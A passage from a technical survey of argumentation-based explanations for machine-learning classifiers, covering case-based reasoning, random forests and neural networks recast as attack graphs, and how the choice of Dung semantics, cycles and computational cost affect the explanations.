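| AA-CBR pipeline | 75.13 | 62.87 |
| NS-CL, a neuro-symbolic model without argumentation | 82.43 | 91.29 |

(The six-class data come from a seven-class set. De Olim Gaul and colleagues left out the class that depends on the relative position of objects, because it would have required too many features.)

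The AA-CBR pipeline's accuracy depended little on the training set's colour pattern. With three classes, it was 75.59% on validation images with the same pattern and 75.13% on the test images, while NS-CL's fell from 98.86% to 82.43%. NS-CL was still more accurate on both the three-class and six-class test sets, by 28 percentage points with six classes.

In this pipeline, the explanation is faithful only from the features onwards. If the network misclassifies a sphere as a cube, the graph will correctly show how "cube" led to the prediction, but it can't reveal the misclassification.

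The same limit applies when language models supply the features. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, both since superseded, read descriptions of past credit applications, judge which were relevant to a new one and extract their features. AA-CBR then made the decision. The researchers measured how often this decision matched the one AA-CBR would have made from the correct features. With GPT-4o and rejection as the default, the match was 98% when the new application had all ten possible features, but only 24% when it had six, which is worse than chance. With ten features, every past case is relevant, so the models had none to exclude. With six, only about one case in 16 is relevant, and the models tended to include too many.

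### Learning the attacks

In all these versions, the designer fixes the order that determines which cases attack which. *Deep Arguing* (Gould and Toni, 2026) trains neural networks to learn this order. The networks give each past case an initial strength and each pair of cases a weight, negative for an attack and positive for a support. A gradual semantics then updates the strengths repeatedly. Each class has its own target argument in place of a single default, and the model predicts the class whose target ends up strongest. The method therefore handles any number of classes directly. Gould and Toni report performance competitive with standard neural networks on tabular and image data.

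The graph still produces the prediction, so the explanation remains faithful to that step. But readers can't check an attack by comparing two lists of features, as they can in AA-CBR, because the reason one image attacks another lies inside a neural network. The guarantee against cycles is also weaker. Two cases can't attack each other, but longer cycles are possible, and training only discourages them with a penalty.

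## Rules taken from a trained model as arguments

AA-CBR explains its predictions faithfully because it makes them itself. A hospital or lender that already relies on another model needs an explanation of that model. A program can provide one by taking rules from the model and letting rules for different classes attack each other. It can copy the rules exactly from a decision tree or random forest, but a neural network contains no explicit rules, so the program has to infer them from the network's outputs and may get them wrong.

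### A random forest as three layers of arguments

The trees in a random forest use different subsets of the features. The forest returns the class with the most votes, or no class if there is a tie. Every path from a tree's root to a leaf is a rule, and exactly one rule in each tree applies to a given input.

Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Explaining Random Forests using Bipolar Argumentation and Markov Networks (Technical Report)*, rewrite a forest as a bipolar framework with three layers:

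- Feature arguments each state one value of a feature, or one range between the cut-offs that the forest uses. Arguments about the same feature attack each other.
- Rule arguments correspond to the leaves of the trees. A feature argument attacks every rule whose conditions it contradicts.
- Class arguments correspond to the possible outputs. Each rule supports its own class and attacks all the others.

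Their example is a forest of two trees that diagnoses patients from their age and three symptoms, A, B and C. The first tree returns "positive" if the patient has A or B, and "negative" otherwise. For patients aged 35 or younger, the second tree returns "positive" if they have B and "negative" if they don't. It uses C only for older patients.

Consider a 25-year-old with both A and B. In the first tree, the rule "A present, so positive" has no accepted attacker and is therefore accepted. The tree's other two rules require A to be absent, so "A present" defeats them. In the second tree, the accepted rule is "35 or younger and B present, so positive". Both accepted rules support "positive" and attack "negative". The four combinations of A and B give these results for younger patients:

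| A | B | First tree | Second tree | Forest | Argument "positive" | Argument "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | positive | positive | positive | accepted | rejected |
| yes | no | positive | negative | tie | undecided | undecided |
| no | yes | positive | positive | positive | accepted | rejected |
| no | no | negative | negative | negative | rejected | accepted |

The table shows that "35 or younger" and B together are a sufficient reason for a positive diagnosis.

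### Why Dung's rule can't take a majority vote

Suppose two of the three trees in a lender's forest vote "repay" and one votes "default", so the forest returns "repay". In Dung's theory, one accepted attacker is enough to reject an argument, however many accepted arguments support it. The single rule for "default" therefore defeats "repay", and the two rules for "repay" defeat "default". With these attacks, Dung's semantics can accept a class only when the trees are unanimous.

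A larger Dung-style graph could still count the votes. In a graph without cycles, an argument is accepted exactly when all its attackers are rejected, so it behaves like a NOR gate, and enough NOR gates can compute a majority. But the graph would be full of auxiliary arguments that mean nothing to the applicant.

Potyka and colleagues instead use a rule that compares numbers. A labelling gives every argument one of the three statuses: accepted, rejected or undecided. An argument's supporters dominate its attackers if

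number of accepted supporters > number of attackers not rejected,

and its attackers dominate its supporters if

number of accepted attackers > number of supporters not rejected.

A labelling is bi-complete if it accepts an argument exactly when all its attackers are rejected or its supporters dominate, and rejects an argument exactly when its attackers dominate. A bi-complete labelling that leaves no argument undecided is bi-stable. In the loan example, "repay" is accepted because it has two accepted supporters and one accepted attacker. "Default" is rejected because it has more accepted attackers than accepted supporters.

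The counting happens only in the class layer. Feature and rule arguments have no supporters, so for them the definition reduces to Dung's, and a single accepted attacker is enough for rejection. The choice of semantics also matters in these layers. Because "A present" and "A absent" attack each other, grounded semantics would leave both undecided, along with the rules that depend on them. A bi-stable labelling must assign one value to every feature, so it describes one kind of input.

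### What the proofs guarantee

A forest's cut-offs divide the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and every tree treats all the inputs in a region alike. Potyka and colleagues prove correctness, meaning that a bi-stable labelling accepts a class exactly when the forest returns that class for the corresponding region. They also prove completeness, meaning that a region has a bi-stable labelling exactly when the forest returns a class for it. In the medical example, younger patients fall into eight regions, because each of the three symptoms may be present or absent. Six of these regions have a bi-stable labelling, and the two with A but not B have none because they are ties.

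For a forest with two classes, these results settle whether the graph is faithful to the model, because they cover every possible input. Comparing important features with SHAP could at most have suggested that the graph resembled the model.

The proofs assume that the class with the most votes has more than half of them, which can be false with three or more classes. Suppose seven trees split three, two and two. The forest returns the class with three votes, but that class has three accepted supporters and four accepted attackers, so the labelling rejects it along with the other two. Completeness also fails, for example when five trees split two, two and one. The forest is tied, but each class has more accepted attackers than supporters, so the labelling rejects all three, leaves nothing undecided and counts as bi-stable.

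A different graph would avoid this problem. For a given input, its arguments would be the one rule that applies in each tree, and two rules would attack each other if they vote for different classes. Each preferred extension then contains all the rules that vote for one class, and the largest extension is the one for the class with the most votes. *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity* has a graph of this shape, with whole models in place of trees. But a step like the Card selection function for sufficient reasons has to count the votes after the semantics has produced the extensions.

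### Searching a forest for reasons

The graph is about as large as the forest. A forest of 100 trees with 50 leaves each has 5,000 rule arguments, which is too many for a person to read. The graph's practical use is therefore to define shorter reasons that a program can search for.

The time to build the graph grows at most with the square of the forest's size, but answering questions about the graph can be much harder. Deciding whether any input produces a tie is NP-complete, even when all features are yes-or-no and no tree has more than four leaves. The proof takes a logical formula made up of clauses and builds one small tree for each clause, which votes 1 if the clause is true. It then adds an equal number of trees that always vote 0. A tie occurs exactly when every clause is true, so an efficient test for ties would also efficiently decide whether the formula can be satisfied, which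 is a standard hard problem in logic. Counting the ties is #P-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for counting problems.

Potyka and colleagues therefore estimate reasons by sampling. Their program picks regions at random, runs the forest on each, discards ties and counts how often feature values and classes occur together. A feature value is almost sufficient for a class if at least 90% of the sampled regions with that value receive the class, and that share is at least a tenth higher than the class's overall rate. A value is almost necessary if at least 90% of the sampled regions in the class have it. These frequencies estimate probabilities in a Markov network, which represents a large probability distribution as a product of smaller functions. The program builds the network directly from the forest, without computing any extension of the argument graph.

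| Data | Regions without a tie | Example of an almost sufficient reason | Estimate | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 98% | petal length 5.0 to 5.14 cm, so *virginica* | 1.00 | 407 |
| Mushroom | 97.5% | foul odour, so poisonous | 0.99 | 4,982 |
| Pima diabetes | 98% | glucose above 196.5, so diabetes | 0.95 | 228 |

On a laptop, 10,000 samples took about 50 seconds. The estimates for pairs of feature values were rougher because each had only about 100 samples. Even when 407 samples contain no exception, the true exception rate could still be about 0.7%, and the paper warns against treating an estimate of 1 as a guarantee.

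The percentages also describe regions rather than patients or mushrooms. A family-history score range of 1.180 to 1.181 counts the same as a much wider range, so a reason with an estimate of 0.93 may apply to almost nobody. The mushroom data have a separate yes-or-no column for each odour, and sampling those columns independently produces mushrooms with two odours or none.

This sampling can also make a weak reason look strong. The forest classified only 1,380 of roughly 9,750 untied mushroom samples as edible and the rest, about 86%, as poisonous. The paper lists a cap that is neither bell-shaped nor fibrous as a reason for "poisonous", with an estimate of 0.90. That is only slightly above the overall rate, and less than the 10% relative increase the paper requires.

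Rago and colleagues classify the method as approximating a model, but for two classes the graph is exact and only the estimated reasons are approximate.

### Rules inferred from a neural network

Vilone and Longo (2022), in *A Global Model-Agnostic XAI method*, start from a neural network with two hidden layers. They group the data by the network's predicted class, then use a clustering algorithm to find dense clusters within each group. Each cluster becomes a rule that gives the minimum and maximum of every relevant feature. For example, a cluster of accepted loan applicants might produce the rule "if income is between 40,000 and 70,000 and age is between 30 and 50, accept".

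Each rule is a box around a cluster. A box around an L-shaped cluster also covers the empty corner, where the network may predict another class. Boxes for different classes can therefore overlap, and when they do, their rules conflict. If one box lies inside the other, Vilone and Longo treat the inner rule as an exception that undercuts the outer one. If the boxes only partly overlap, the rules rebut each other.

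The weight of an attack from rule X to rule Y is the share of the overlap that the network assigns to X's class:

w(X, Y) = instances in the overlap with X's class ÷ all instances in the overlap.

The program deletes any attack with a weight below 0.55. The first two rows below are the paper's own cases, and the third adds another class, R:

| Instances in the overlap | Attack by the rule for Q | Attack by the rule for S | What remains |
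|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Q, 30 S | 0.40 | 0.60 | S attacks Q |
| 20 Q, 21 S | 0.49 | 0.51 | nothing |
| 50 Q, 10 S, 40 R | 0.50 | 0.10 | nothing |

In the first case, the rule for S wins. In the second, the evidence is too close to favour either rule, so both attacks disappear. Under any of the four Dung semantics, every extension would then contain both contradictory rules, because neither has an attacker. The set would count as conflict-free only because the graph no longer records the conflict. In the third case, the network's outputs favour Q over S by five to one within the overlap, but instances of R dilute the weight enough to remove the attack.

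Vilone and Longo don't use a Dung semantics. They apply the categoriser, a ranking-based semantics that considers only the rules whose conditions the input meets. It gives each rule the strength

strength(X) = 1 ÷ (1 + the sum of the strengths of X's attackers).

In the 20-against-30 case, the rule for S has strength 1 and the rule for Q has strength 1/2, so the method returns S. In the 20-against-21 case, both rules have strength 1, so the method counts the top-ranked rules for each class, finds one for each and treats the input as undecided. If a second unattacked rule for S also applied, S would win by two to one. The result of a conflict that the program had left unresolved because it was too close would then depend on how many boxes the clustering algorithm happened to produce.

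The cut-off of 0.55 comes from a looser use of the inconsistency budget. *An examination of the effect of the inconsistency budget in weighted argumentation frameworks* (Vilone and Longo, 2023) explains that a budget normally limits the total weight of the attacks that one may ignore. With a budget of 0.55, one could ignore either attack in the 20-against-21 case but not both, because their weights add up to 1, so the contradiction would remain in the graph. Applying 0.55 to each attack separately allows both to be ignored, which removes the contradiction.

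In the 2023 paper's tests on five datasets, thresholds from 10% to 90% had a limited effect on the quality scores. Most of the changes came above 50%, where the number of deleted attacks rose sharply. The 2022 weights would produce this pattern for two classes, because at least one of the two attacks then has a weight of 0.5 or more, so a threshold below 50% can't delete both. The categoriser ignores weights, so any attack that isn't deleted counts in full.

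Close conflicts between rules can also stay unresolved in the graph. In *Argumentation-based Explainable Machine Learning (ArgEML)* (Prentzas, Gavrielidou and colleagues, 2022), rules may come from a random forest, and two conflicting rules of equal strength attack each other. Each can defend itself, so the system reports both classes as plausible and gives a reason for each. It makes a definite prediction only when no admissible argument supports a rival class. ArgEML also adds exceptions and priorities to correct the rules' errors on the data. This makes the finished system a new classifier, so its explanations apply to its own predictions rather than the forest's.

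### Fewer rules, lower fidelity

Vilone and Longo compared their method with C4.5, a standard algorithm for building decision trees. Fidelity here is the share of instances on which the rules and the network agree.

| Data | Fidelity, arguments | Fidelity, tree | Rules, arguments | Rules, tree | Conditions per rule, arguments | Conditions per rule, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 294 | 4,064 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
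| Avila (copyists of a Bible) | 0.52 | 0.59 | 139 | 1,614 | 9.0 | 11.4 |
| Credit card default | 0.80 | 0.99 | 491 | 686 | 7.0 | 12.1 |
| Hotel bookings | 0.52 | 0.97 | 151 | 6,041 | 32.3 | 15.8 |
| Online shoppers | 1.00 | 1.00 | 108 | 52 | 2.0 | 6.3 |

The argument-based method used fewer rules on four of the five datasets, and the paper concludes that its rules are simpler and easier to understand. But 151 rules with 32 conditions each are no easier for a person to understand than 6,041 shorter ones. The paper also says the method's rules were fewer and shorter on every dataset except the shopping data, although its hotel rules were twice as long as the tree's.

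Fidelity is the more serious problem. On hotel bookings, the rules disagreed with the network almost half the time, so they would often explain a prediction that the network hadn't made. Larger overlaps may be part of the reason. The paper's overlap score was lowest for online shoppers, at 0.15, where fidelity was perfect, and highest for hotel bookings, at 0.99. On the Avila data, the surviving attacks also affected the rules for one of the twelve copyists so strongly that the method left that class out.

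Some of the baseline figures are doubtful. The network was right on at least 91% of the Avila data, and the tree agreed with it on 59%, so the tree should have been right on at least 50%, but the paper reports 12%. These figures can't all be correct if they refer to the same instances. The tree's advantage on Adult, credit cards and hotel bookings doesn't depend on this result.

SpArX, another method for neural networks, keeps more of the network's structure. It first makes the network sparser and then maps it to a bipolar graph with numerical strengths, as Peacock, Mansi and colleagues describe in *On the Impact of Sparsification on Quantitative Argumentative Explanations in Neural Networks*. The graph is equivalent to the sparse network, so any loss of fidelity comes from the sparsification.

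### Decision trees as attack graphs

A single small decision tree is already readable, so an argument graph built from it has to offer something more. *Towards Argumentative Decision Graphs* (Dondio, 2021) proposes graphs in which each argument has one feature value as its premise and may have a class as its conclusion. *A novel structured argumentation framework for improved explainability of classification tasks* (Rizzo and Longo, 2023) introduces the extended argumentative decision graph (xADG), in which an argument can have several premises joined by "and" or "or".

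Each branch of the tree becomes an argument. The first tree in the medical example gives four: "A present, so positive", "A absent", "B present, so positive" and "B absent, so negative". "A absent" has no conclusion because that branch leads to another test. Only arguments that match the patient are included. For a patient with A but not B, "A present, so positive" and "B absent, so negative" both match but have opposite conclusions. The tree tests A first and returns "positive", so the first argument has to attack the second.

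This works for any tree if each branch attacks every argument beneath its sibling branches. Siblings require incompatible values of the same feature, so no matching argument attacks the path that the input follows. Any matching argument off that path lies beneath a branch that the input didn't take, and the sibling branch on the path attacks that argument. The accepted arguments are therefore exactly those on the path. Every attack leads deeper into the tree, so the graph has no cycles and all four semantics give the same result.

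Rizzo and Longo use grounded semantics and argue informally that the graph is equivalent to the tree. However, their printed algorithm, taken literally, also adds an attack from "B absent" to "A present". Grounded semantics would then accept neither argument for this patient and the graph would make no prediction, so the graph is equivalent to the tree only if the attack runs one way.

They then shrink the graph in three steps:

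1. If sibling leaves have the same class, the program removes the test above them.
2. If two arguments have the same conclusion, attackers and targets, it joins them with "or".
3. If an argument without a conclusion attacks others, it deletes that argument and adds the opposite condition to its targets. In the second medical tree, for example, "35 or younger" attacks the arguments about symptom C, so those arguments gain the condition "over 35".

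Rizzo and Longo note that the second step is safe for Dung's semantics but not for the categoriser, because merging arguments changes the number of attackers.

The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals over 100 runs. The number of leaves follows from the reported number of nodes, since each test has two branches. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies within each class, so with two classes, a classifier that always guesses the same one scores 0.5.

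| Data | Leaves in the tree | Arguments | Attacks | Premises per argument | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | about 14 | 8.3–9.0 | 7.7–9.6 | 2.6–2.7 | 0.940–0.946 | 0.939–0.946 |
| Census | about 14 | 8.4–8.9 | 6.4–8.3 | 2.5–2.6 | 0.839–0.841 | 0.728–0.732 |
| Bank | 8 | 6.8–7.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0.898–0.900 | 0.651–0.658 |
| Heart attack | 8 | 3.2–3.7 | 1.0–1.3 | 1.1–1.3 | 0.796–0.809 | 0.600–0.611 |

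An earlier method that builds such graphs without a tree used 21 arguments and 78 attacks for the census data, so starting from a tree gives much smaller graphs. However, the earlier method had slightly higher balanced accuracy, at 0.75.

It is less clear that the graph is simpler than the tree itself. The cars tree has about 14 paths with five conditions each, while the graph has about nine arguments with fewer than three premises each. But a reader of the graph also has to follow eight or nine attacks, whereas a reader of the tree needs only one path for a prediction. The first of the three steps would also simplify an ordinary tree, so part of the simplification does not come from argumentation. The heart-attack graph contains about one attack, so there is very little conflict to resolve with the semantics.

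Rizzo and Longo consider the size comparison inconclusive and leave user studies to future work. They see a clearer advantage in revising the graph, because an expert can add an argument or an attack anywhere without rebuilding a tree. For example, a doctor could add an exception for patients who take a certain drug. But if the exception changes any prediction, the revised graph no longer explains the original tree.

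## When the choice of semantics changes the explanation

A graph that Rizzo and Longo derive from a decision tree gives the same explanation under grounded, preferred, stable and semi-stable semantics. But for the original loan file, with its four arguments about income, debts and credit record, the grounded extension is empty, while the other three semantics give two rival sets. The difference comes from cycles, which are chains of attacks that lead back to where they started. Two arguments that attack each other form a cycle of length two. Cycles of even length can produce rival extensions, and cycles of odd length can leave arguments undecided.

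### Even and odd cycles

If a finite graph has no cycles, all four semantics return its grounded extension G. To see why, suppose G left some argument undecided. At least one of that argument's attackers would also be undecided, because if G attacked them all, it would defend the argument and therefore contain it. The same reasoning applies to the undecided attacker, so one could keep stepping back from one undecided argument to another. Because the graph is finite, these steps would eventually return to an argument already visited, which would make a cycle. G therefore contains or attacks every argument. Every other extension contains G and can't add to it, because G attacks all the remaining arguments. Young proves the same result for infinite graphs in which no chain of attackers goes back forever.

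Chen and Endriss (2017), in *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, value acyclic graphs because they make decisions less dependent on a disputable choice of semantics. They also show that combining acyclic graphs can produce a cycle. Suppose each of three experts accepts a different two of the attacks a → b, b → c and c → a. No expert's graph has a cycle, but two experts accept each attack, so a majority vote keeps all three attacks and creates one. The causal feature graphs from 2026 carry a similar risk because they merge two runs of the discovery algorithm and can keep an arrow that only one run found.

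Some cycles don't make the semantics disagree. Baroni and colleagues give an example in which a attacks b, while b and c attack each other. The grounded extension is {a, c}, which leaves no argument undecided. In general, the four semantics agree exactly when the grounded extension leaves no argument undecided, so one can test for agreement by computing it and checking for undecided arguments.

A finite argument graph can have more than one preferred extension only if it contains an even cycle. Suppose every argument in the graph has an attacker, and S is a non-empty admissible set. We can walk backwards from a member of S to one of its attackers, then to a member of S that attacks this attacker, and continue in the same way. Because the graph is finite, the walk must eventually return to an argument, and because it alternates between members of S and outsiders, it can do so only after an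 even number of steps. The same reasoning applies to the arguments that the grounded extension leaves undecided, so if the graph has no even cycles, no admissible set contains any of them. Grounded, preferred and semi-stable semantics then return the same single set, and stable semantics returns either that set or no extension.

Preferred and stable semantics can disagree only if the attacks contain an odd cycle, as Dung proved in 1995. Let E be a preferred extension that leaves some arguments undecided. Pick a group of undecided arguments that can all reach one another along attacks and that no other undecided argument attacks. If the group has no odd cycle, it is either a single argument, which could join E, or it splits into two camps with no attacks inside either. Each camp, together with E, attacks all the camp's attackers, so either camp could join E. But E is preferred, so nothing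 can be added to it. Without odd cycles, then, every preferred extension is stable, and because a preferred extension always exists, so does a stable one.

### Mutual attacks and preferences

If every attack is mutual and no argument attacks itself, the preferred, stable and semi-stable extensions are exactly the maximal conflict-free sets, even when the graph contains odd cycles. Every conflict-free set is admissible because its members attack all of their attackers. A maximal conflict-free set is also stable, because each argument outside it conflicts with some member, which therefore attacks that argument.

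The grounded extension of such a graph consists of the unattacked arguments, which attack nothing and so can't defend any others. Sceptical acceptance gives the same result under the other three semantics. If y attacks x, some maximal conflict-free set contains y and excludes x, so only unattacked arguments belong to every such set.

Designers often start with arguments that attack each other, then delete one of the two attacks because they consider one argument stronger, as when the lender decides that debts outweigh income. *Querying and Repairing Inconsistent Prioritized Knowledge Bases* (Bienvenu and Bourgaux, 2020) studies this process in databases whose facts contradict one another, and proves that preferred and stable semantics still agree if the preferences have no cycles. Earlier work had also required the preferences to be transitive.

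The idea of the proof is to follow one-way attacks backwards through the arguments that a preferred extension leaves undecided. Because the preferences have no cycles, this must end at an argument that attacks all of its undecided attackers in return. That argument can defend itself, so the extension could have included it.

Preferred and grounded semantics can still differ in these graphs. Bienvenu and Bourgaux give an example whose graph has the same shape as that of the original loan file. Both ways of repairing the database in their example keep a fact that the grounded extension omits.

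### The path conditions of October 2026

Zhang and Liu extended these results in October 2026 by looking at paths of attacks. They choose a set of paths, such as all paths of even length, and write x ≺ y if the set contains both a path from x to y and a path to y from an argument that x attacks. For even paths, this means that x both indirectly defends and indirectly attacks y. Preferred and stable semantics agree on a finite graph if it has no self-attacks and no chain of ≺ relations leads from an argument back to itself. This holds for even paths and several other sets of paths.

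To prove it, they take an undecided argument with nothing below it and collect every undecided argument that has a path to it from the set. An attack inside the collection would put something below the chosen argument, so there can be none. One can also extend a path backwards by two steps, from an attacker to something that attacks the attacker, so the collection defends itself. (An undecided argument that returns all its undecided attacks is simpler still, because it defends itself alone.)

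For a finite graph without self-attacks, either of these conditions is enough:

- no cycle consists entirely of one-way attacks;
- every odd cycle contains at least two mutual attacks.

Zhang and Liu state the condition on one-way attacks only for even cycles, but they allow a cycle to repeat arguments. Going around an odd cycle twice therefore counts as an even cycle, so the condition applies to odd cycles too. In finite graphs, this means the condition covers the same cases as the result on preferences.

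The two conditions cover different graphs. If a and b attack each other, b attacks c and c attacks a, the ring of three contains only one mutual attack, but no cycle is entirely one-way. The only preferred extension is {b}, which is stable. A one-way ring of four has no odd cycle, and its two preferred extensions, each made up of alternate arguments, are also stable.

Requiring longer and longer one-way paths gives an infinite series of conditions, but the authors prove that only three are distinct. Another series, which does not collapse in this way, lets one ignore an attacker if another attacker of the same target has a strictly smaller set of attackers. Suppose b, c and d form a one-way ring in which b attacks c, c attacks d and d attacks b, and an unattacked argument a also attacks b. One can then ignore d's attack on b, because a is harder to defeat, and the ring no longer counts as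 a cycle. The extension is {a, c} under every semantics.

These conditions need to hold only among the arguments that the grounded extension leaves undecided, so a program can compute the grounded extension first and then check the conditions on those arguments.

### Which constructions leave a choice

The theorems give these results for the main ways of building the graph:

| Construction | Possible cycles | What the choice of semantics can change |
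|---|---|---|
| Past cases without contradictions | none | nothing |
| Decision graphs from trees | none | nothing |
| Past cases with contradictions | mutual attacks only | grounded against the other three |
| Sufficient reasons | mutual attacks only | grounded against the other three |
| Rules for two classes | even cycles only | grounded against the other three |
| Rules for three or more classes | odd cycles too | potentially all four |
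| Feature values, after supports become attacks | odd cycles too | potentially all four |

When the arguments are sufficient reasons, the only choice is between grounded semantics, which gives a cautious answer, and stable, preferred or semi-stable semantics, which all give the same list of maximal conflict-free sets. Narrowing that list requires a further rule, such as Amgoud and colleagues' selection functions.

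Rules that attack only rules for other classes can form an odd cycle when there are three classes but not when there are two, because with two classes every attack switches class and a chain must switch an even number of times to return to its start. In the rules that Vilone and Longo infer from a neural network, the network's majority prediction in an overlap decides which rule attacks the other. The rule for class Q may therefore attack the rule for R, which may attack the rule for S, which may attack the rule for Q. For an applicant who meets the conditions of all three rules, stable semantics then has no extension and preferred semantics returns the empty set. The categoriser, the numerical method that Vilone and Longo use, gives all three rules the same strength, about 0.62, so it doesn't favour a class either.

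Grounded semantics is of little use for feature graphs in which each feature contributes at least two rival values. Male and female attack each other, as do first class and third class, and the two outcomes. Every argument then has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty whatever the correlations are.

The other three semantics would agree on Arg-XAI's graphs if the tool stopped before converting supports into attacks. Its one-way attacks always run from a more common value to a rarer one, so they can't form a cycle by themselves. Every cycle therefore contains a mutual attack, which is enough for preferred and stable semantics to agree.

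The conversion removes this guarantee. Suppose w attacks x and y, y attacks z, and z supports x, with every relation one-way. The attacks alone give {w, z} under all four semantics. But the rule that a supporter attacks its target's attacker adds an attack from z to w. This creates a cycle from w to y to z and back to w, so no stable extension exists and the only preferred extension is empty. The standard conversion for deductive support would instead add an attack from w to z, which creates no cycle. A complete feature graph would also contain rivals of these four values, and accepting a rival may break the cycle. The published Titanic and diabetes profiles are stable when all the attacks between rival values are present, so these graphs have stable extensions. They may also have preferred extensions that are not stable, and none of the theorems rules that out.

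### How a ring elsewhere can remove an argument

Caminada's five-argument example shows what such a disagreement can do to an explanation. Suppose a lender's file contains these arguments:

- a: income is high, so the applicant will repay;
- b: the public register lists large debts, so the applicant will default;
- c: the bank's file is reliable;
- d: the employer's file is reliable;
- e: the phone company's file is reliable.

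Arguments a and b attack each other. The bank's file lacks the debts in the public register, so b attacks c. The bank's file lists the employer's file as out of date, so c attacks d. The employer's file lists the phone company's as out of date, so d attacks e. The phone company's file lists the bank's as out of date, so e attacks c.

Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty. Accepting a means rejecting b, which leaves the three files, c, d and e, attacking one another. None of them can be accepted alongside a. For example, c would need d to defend it against e, but c attacks d. Accepting b means rejecting both a and c. Once c is rejected, d can be accepted, and e is rejected because d attacks it.

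| Semantics | Extensions | Sceptically accepted | Credulously accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | ∅ | none | none |
| Preferred | {a}, {b, d} | none | a, b, d |
| Stable | {b, d} | b, d | b, d |
| Semi-stable | {b, d} | b, d | b, d |

Young gives a quick test for whether preferred and stable semantics agree. In a graph without self-attacks, they agree exactly when every preferred extension is a maximal conflict-free set. The set {a} is not maximal, because {a, c} is also conflict-free.

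Zhang and Liu give a criterion for when a stable extension exists: some admissible set must attack every odd cycle that contains at most one mutual attack. {b} attacks the ring of three files and {a} does not. (Without b's attack on c, there would be no stable extension, and semi-stable semantics would keep both {a} and {b}.)

Stable semantics therefore drops the whole case for repayment, even though a and b attack each other and neither the income nor the debts have become more convincing. The only difference is that b also attacks one of three files that attack each other's accuracy in a ring, and no chain of attacks leads from those files to a or b. If the lender removed all three files, {a} and {b} would both be stable. Under grounded and preferred semantics, an argument's status depends only on the arguments that attack it, directly or through a chain of attacks, so the ring makes no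 difference to a.

### Does deciding more make a better explanation?

*A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* prefers semi-stable semantics because it guarantees that an extension exists and because it is decisive. Stable semantics lacks this guarantee, but preferred semantics has it too. Semi-stable semantics also doesn't avoid the problem in the loan example, because a stable extension exists there, and in such cases semi-stable and stable semantics give the same result.

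The case for a semantics that decides more arguments is strongest when an extension should describe a complete profile. Every Titanic passenger had an age and a ticket class, so a profile that leaves age undecided looks unfinished. But explaining the decision about a particular passenger doesn't require a semantics to choose the age, because it is already in the record. And if the profile should show why people of a certain type survived, leaving out an irrelevant age would improve it.

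In the loan example, {b, d} settles all five arguments and {a} settles only two. The three additional verdicts concern which organisation keeps its files up to date, which doesn't help explain whether the applicant will repay. If the lender's classifier had returned "will repay", the method would have no explanation for that decision, because no semi-stable extension contains a. Preferred semantics would at least provide {a}.

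Preferred semantics probably wouldn't remove the puzzling "age under 6.5" from the Titanic profile for death, because a maximal admissible set also has to include one of two age ranges that attack only each other. Grounded semantics would leave both ranges undecided, but in a graph full of rival values it would leave everything else undecided too.

Baroni and colleagues describe a compromise called ideal semantics. They compare it to a meeting where each participant holds one of the preferred positions. The participants keep only the verdicts they all share, then withdraw any that they can't defend as a group. The result is the largest admissible set that every preferred extension contains. If a and b attack each other and b also attacks itself, the grounded extension is empty but the ideal extension is {a}, since nobody can consistently accept b. In both loan examples, the ideal extension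 is empty. Even d in the original file is excluded, because it can't defend itself alone.

It is safer to explain a classifier by computing the preferred extensions and listing the arguments each one leaves undecided. The semi-stable extensions are always among them, so none of them is missed. A reader of the five-argument file would see a case for repayment, a case for default and an unresolved conflict between three files. However, there may be many preferred extensions, and someone still has to choose which to present.

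### Comparisons on real data

Running several semantics on the same dataset could show how often these differences matter. For feature graphs, *A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* reports only semi-stable results. Its authors plan to test how other semantics affect the stability and expressiveness of the explanations. They don't report how much of the Titanic or diabetes graphs would be undecided under preferred semantics.

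All four semantics give the same output on Rizzo and Longo's decision graphs and on case graphs without contradictions, so results from these graphs can't supply the missing evidence.

Amgoud and colleagues came closer to comparing semantics in their experiment on sufficient reasons. Their cautious function, which accepts what grounded semantics would accept, explained no instances, while some functions that first select among the stable extensions explained many. But this doesn't favour stable over preferred or semi-stable semantics, because all three give the same extensions here. The improvement came from the selection rule, since accepting only what all the stable extensions share would also have explained no instances.

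### The cost of computing an answer

Grounded semantics is cheap. Building the extension takes at most one round per argument, so the total time is polynomial in the size of the graph. For the other semantics, the difficulty depends on the question. These are the standard worst-case results:

| Semantics | Is x in at least one extension? | Is x in every extension? |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | polynomial time | polynomial time |
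| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Preferred | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Semi-stable | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |

We can quickly check a proposed set that would prove a "yes" answer to an NP question, or a proposed counterexample to a coNP question. Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ questions are one level higher, and checking the set or counterexample for them can itself be a hard problem.

The five-argument example shows why it is harder to decide whether an argument x belongs to some semi-stable extension than to some preferred extension. Every admissible set is contained in a preferred extension, so finding an admissible set that contains x is enough to show that x belongs to a preferred extension. This is not enough for semi-stable semantics. In the example, {a} is admissible, but no semi-stable extension contains a. A program also has to check that no admissible set has a larger range than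 the set it found.

Deciding whether the choice between preferred and stable semantics matters for a given graph is Π₂ᵖ-complete, as Zhang and Liu note. Their conditions on cycles are easier to test and, when they hold, guarantee that the preferred and stable extensions agree. The extensions may also agree in a graph that fails these conditions.

When all attacks are mutual and no argument attacks itself, the preferred extensions are the maximal conflict-free sets. Acceptance is then easy to decide, because every argument belongs to at least one extension and only unattacked arguments belong to all of them. Listing the extensions can still take a long time because there may be so many. Thirty arguments in ten separate groups of three, where all three arguments in a group attack each other, have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 preferred extensions. An algorithm can list them with only polynomial delay between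 one and the next, but there are too many for a person to read as explanations.

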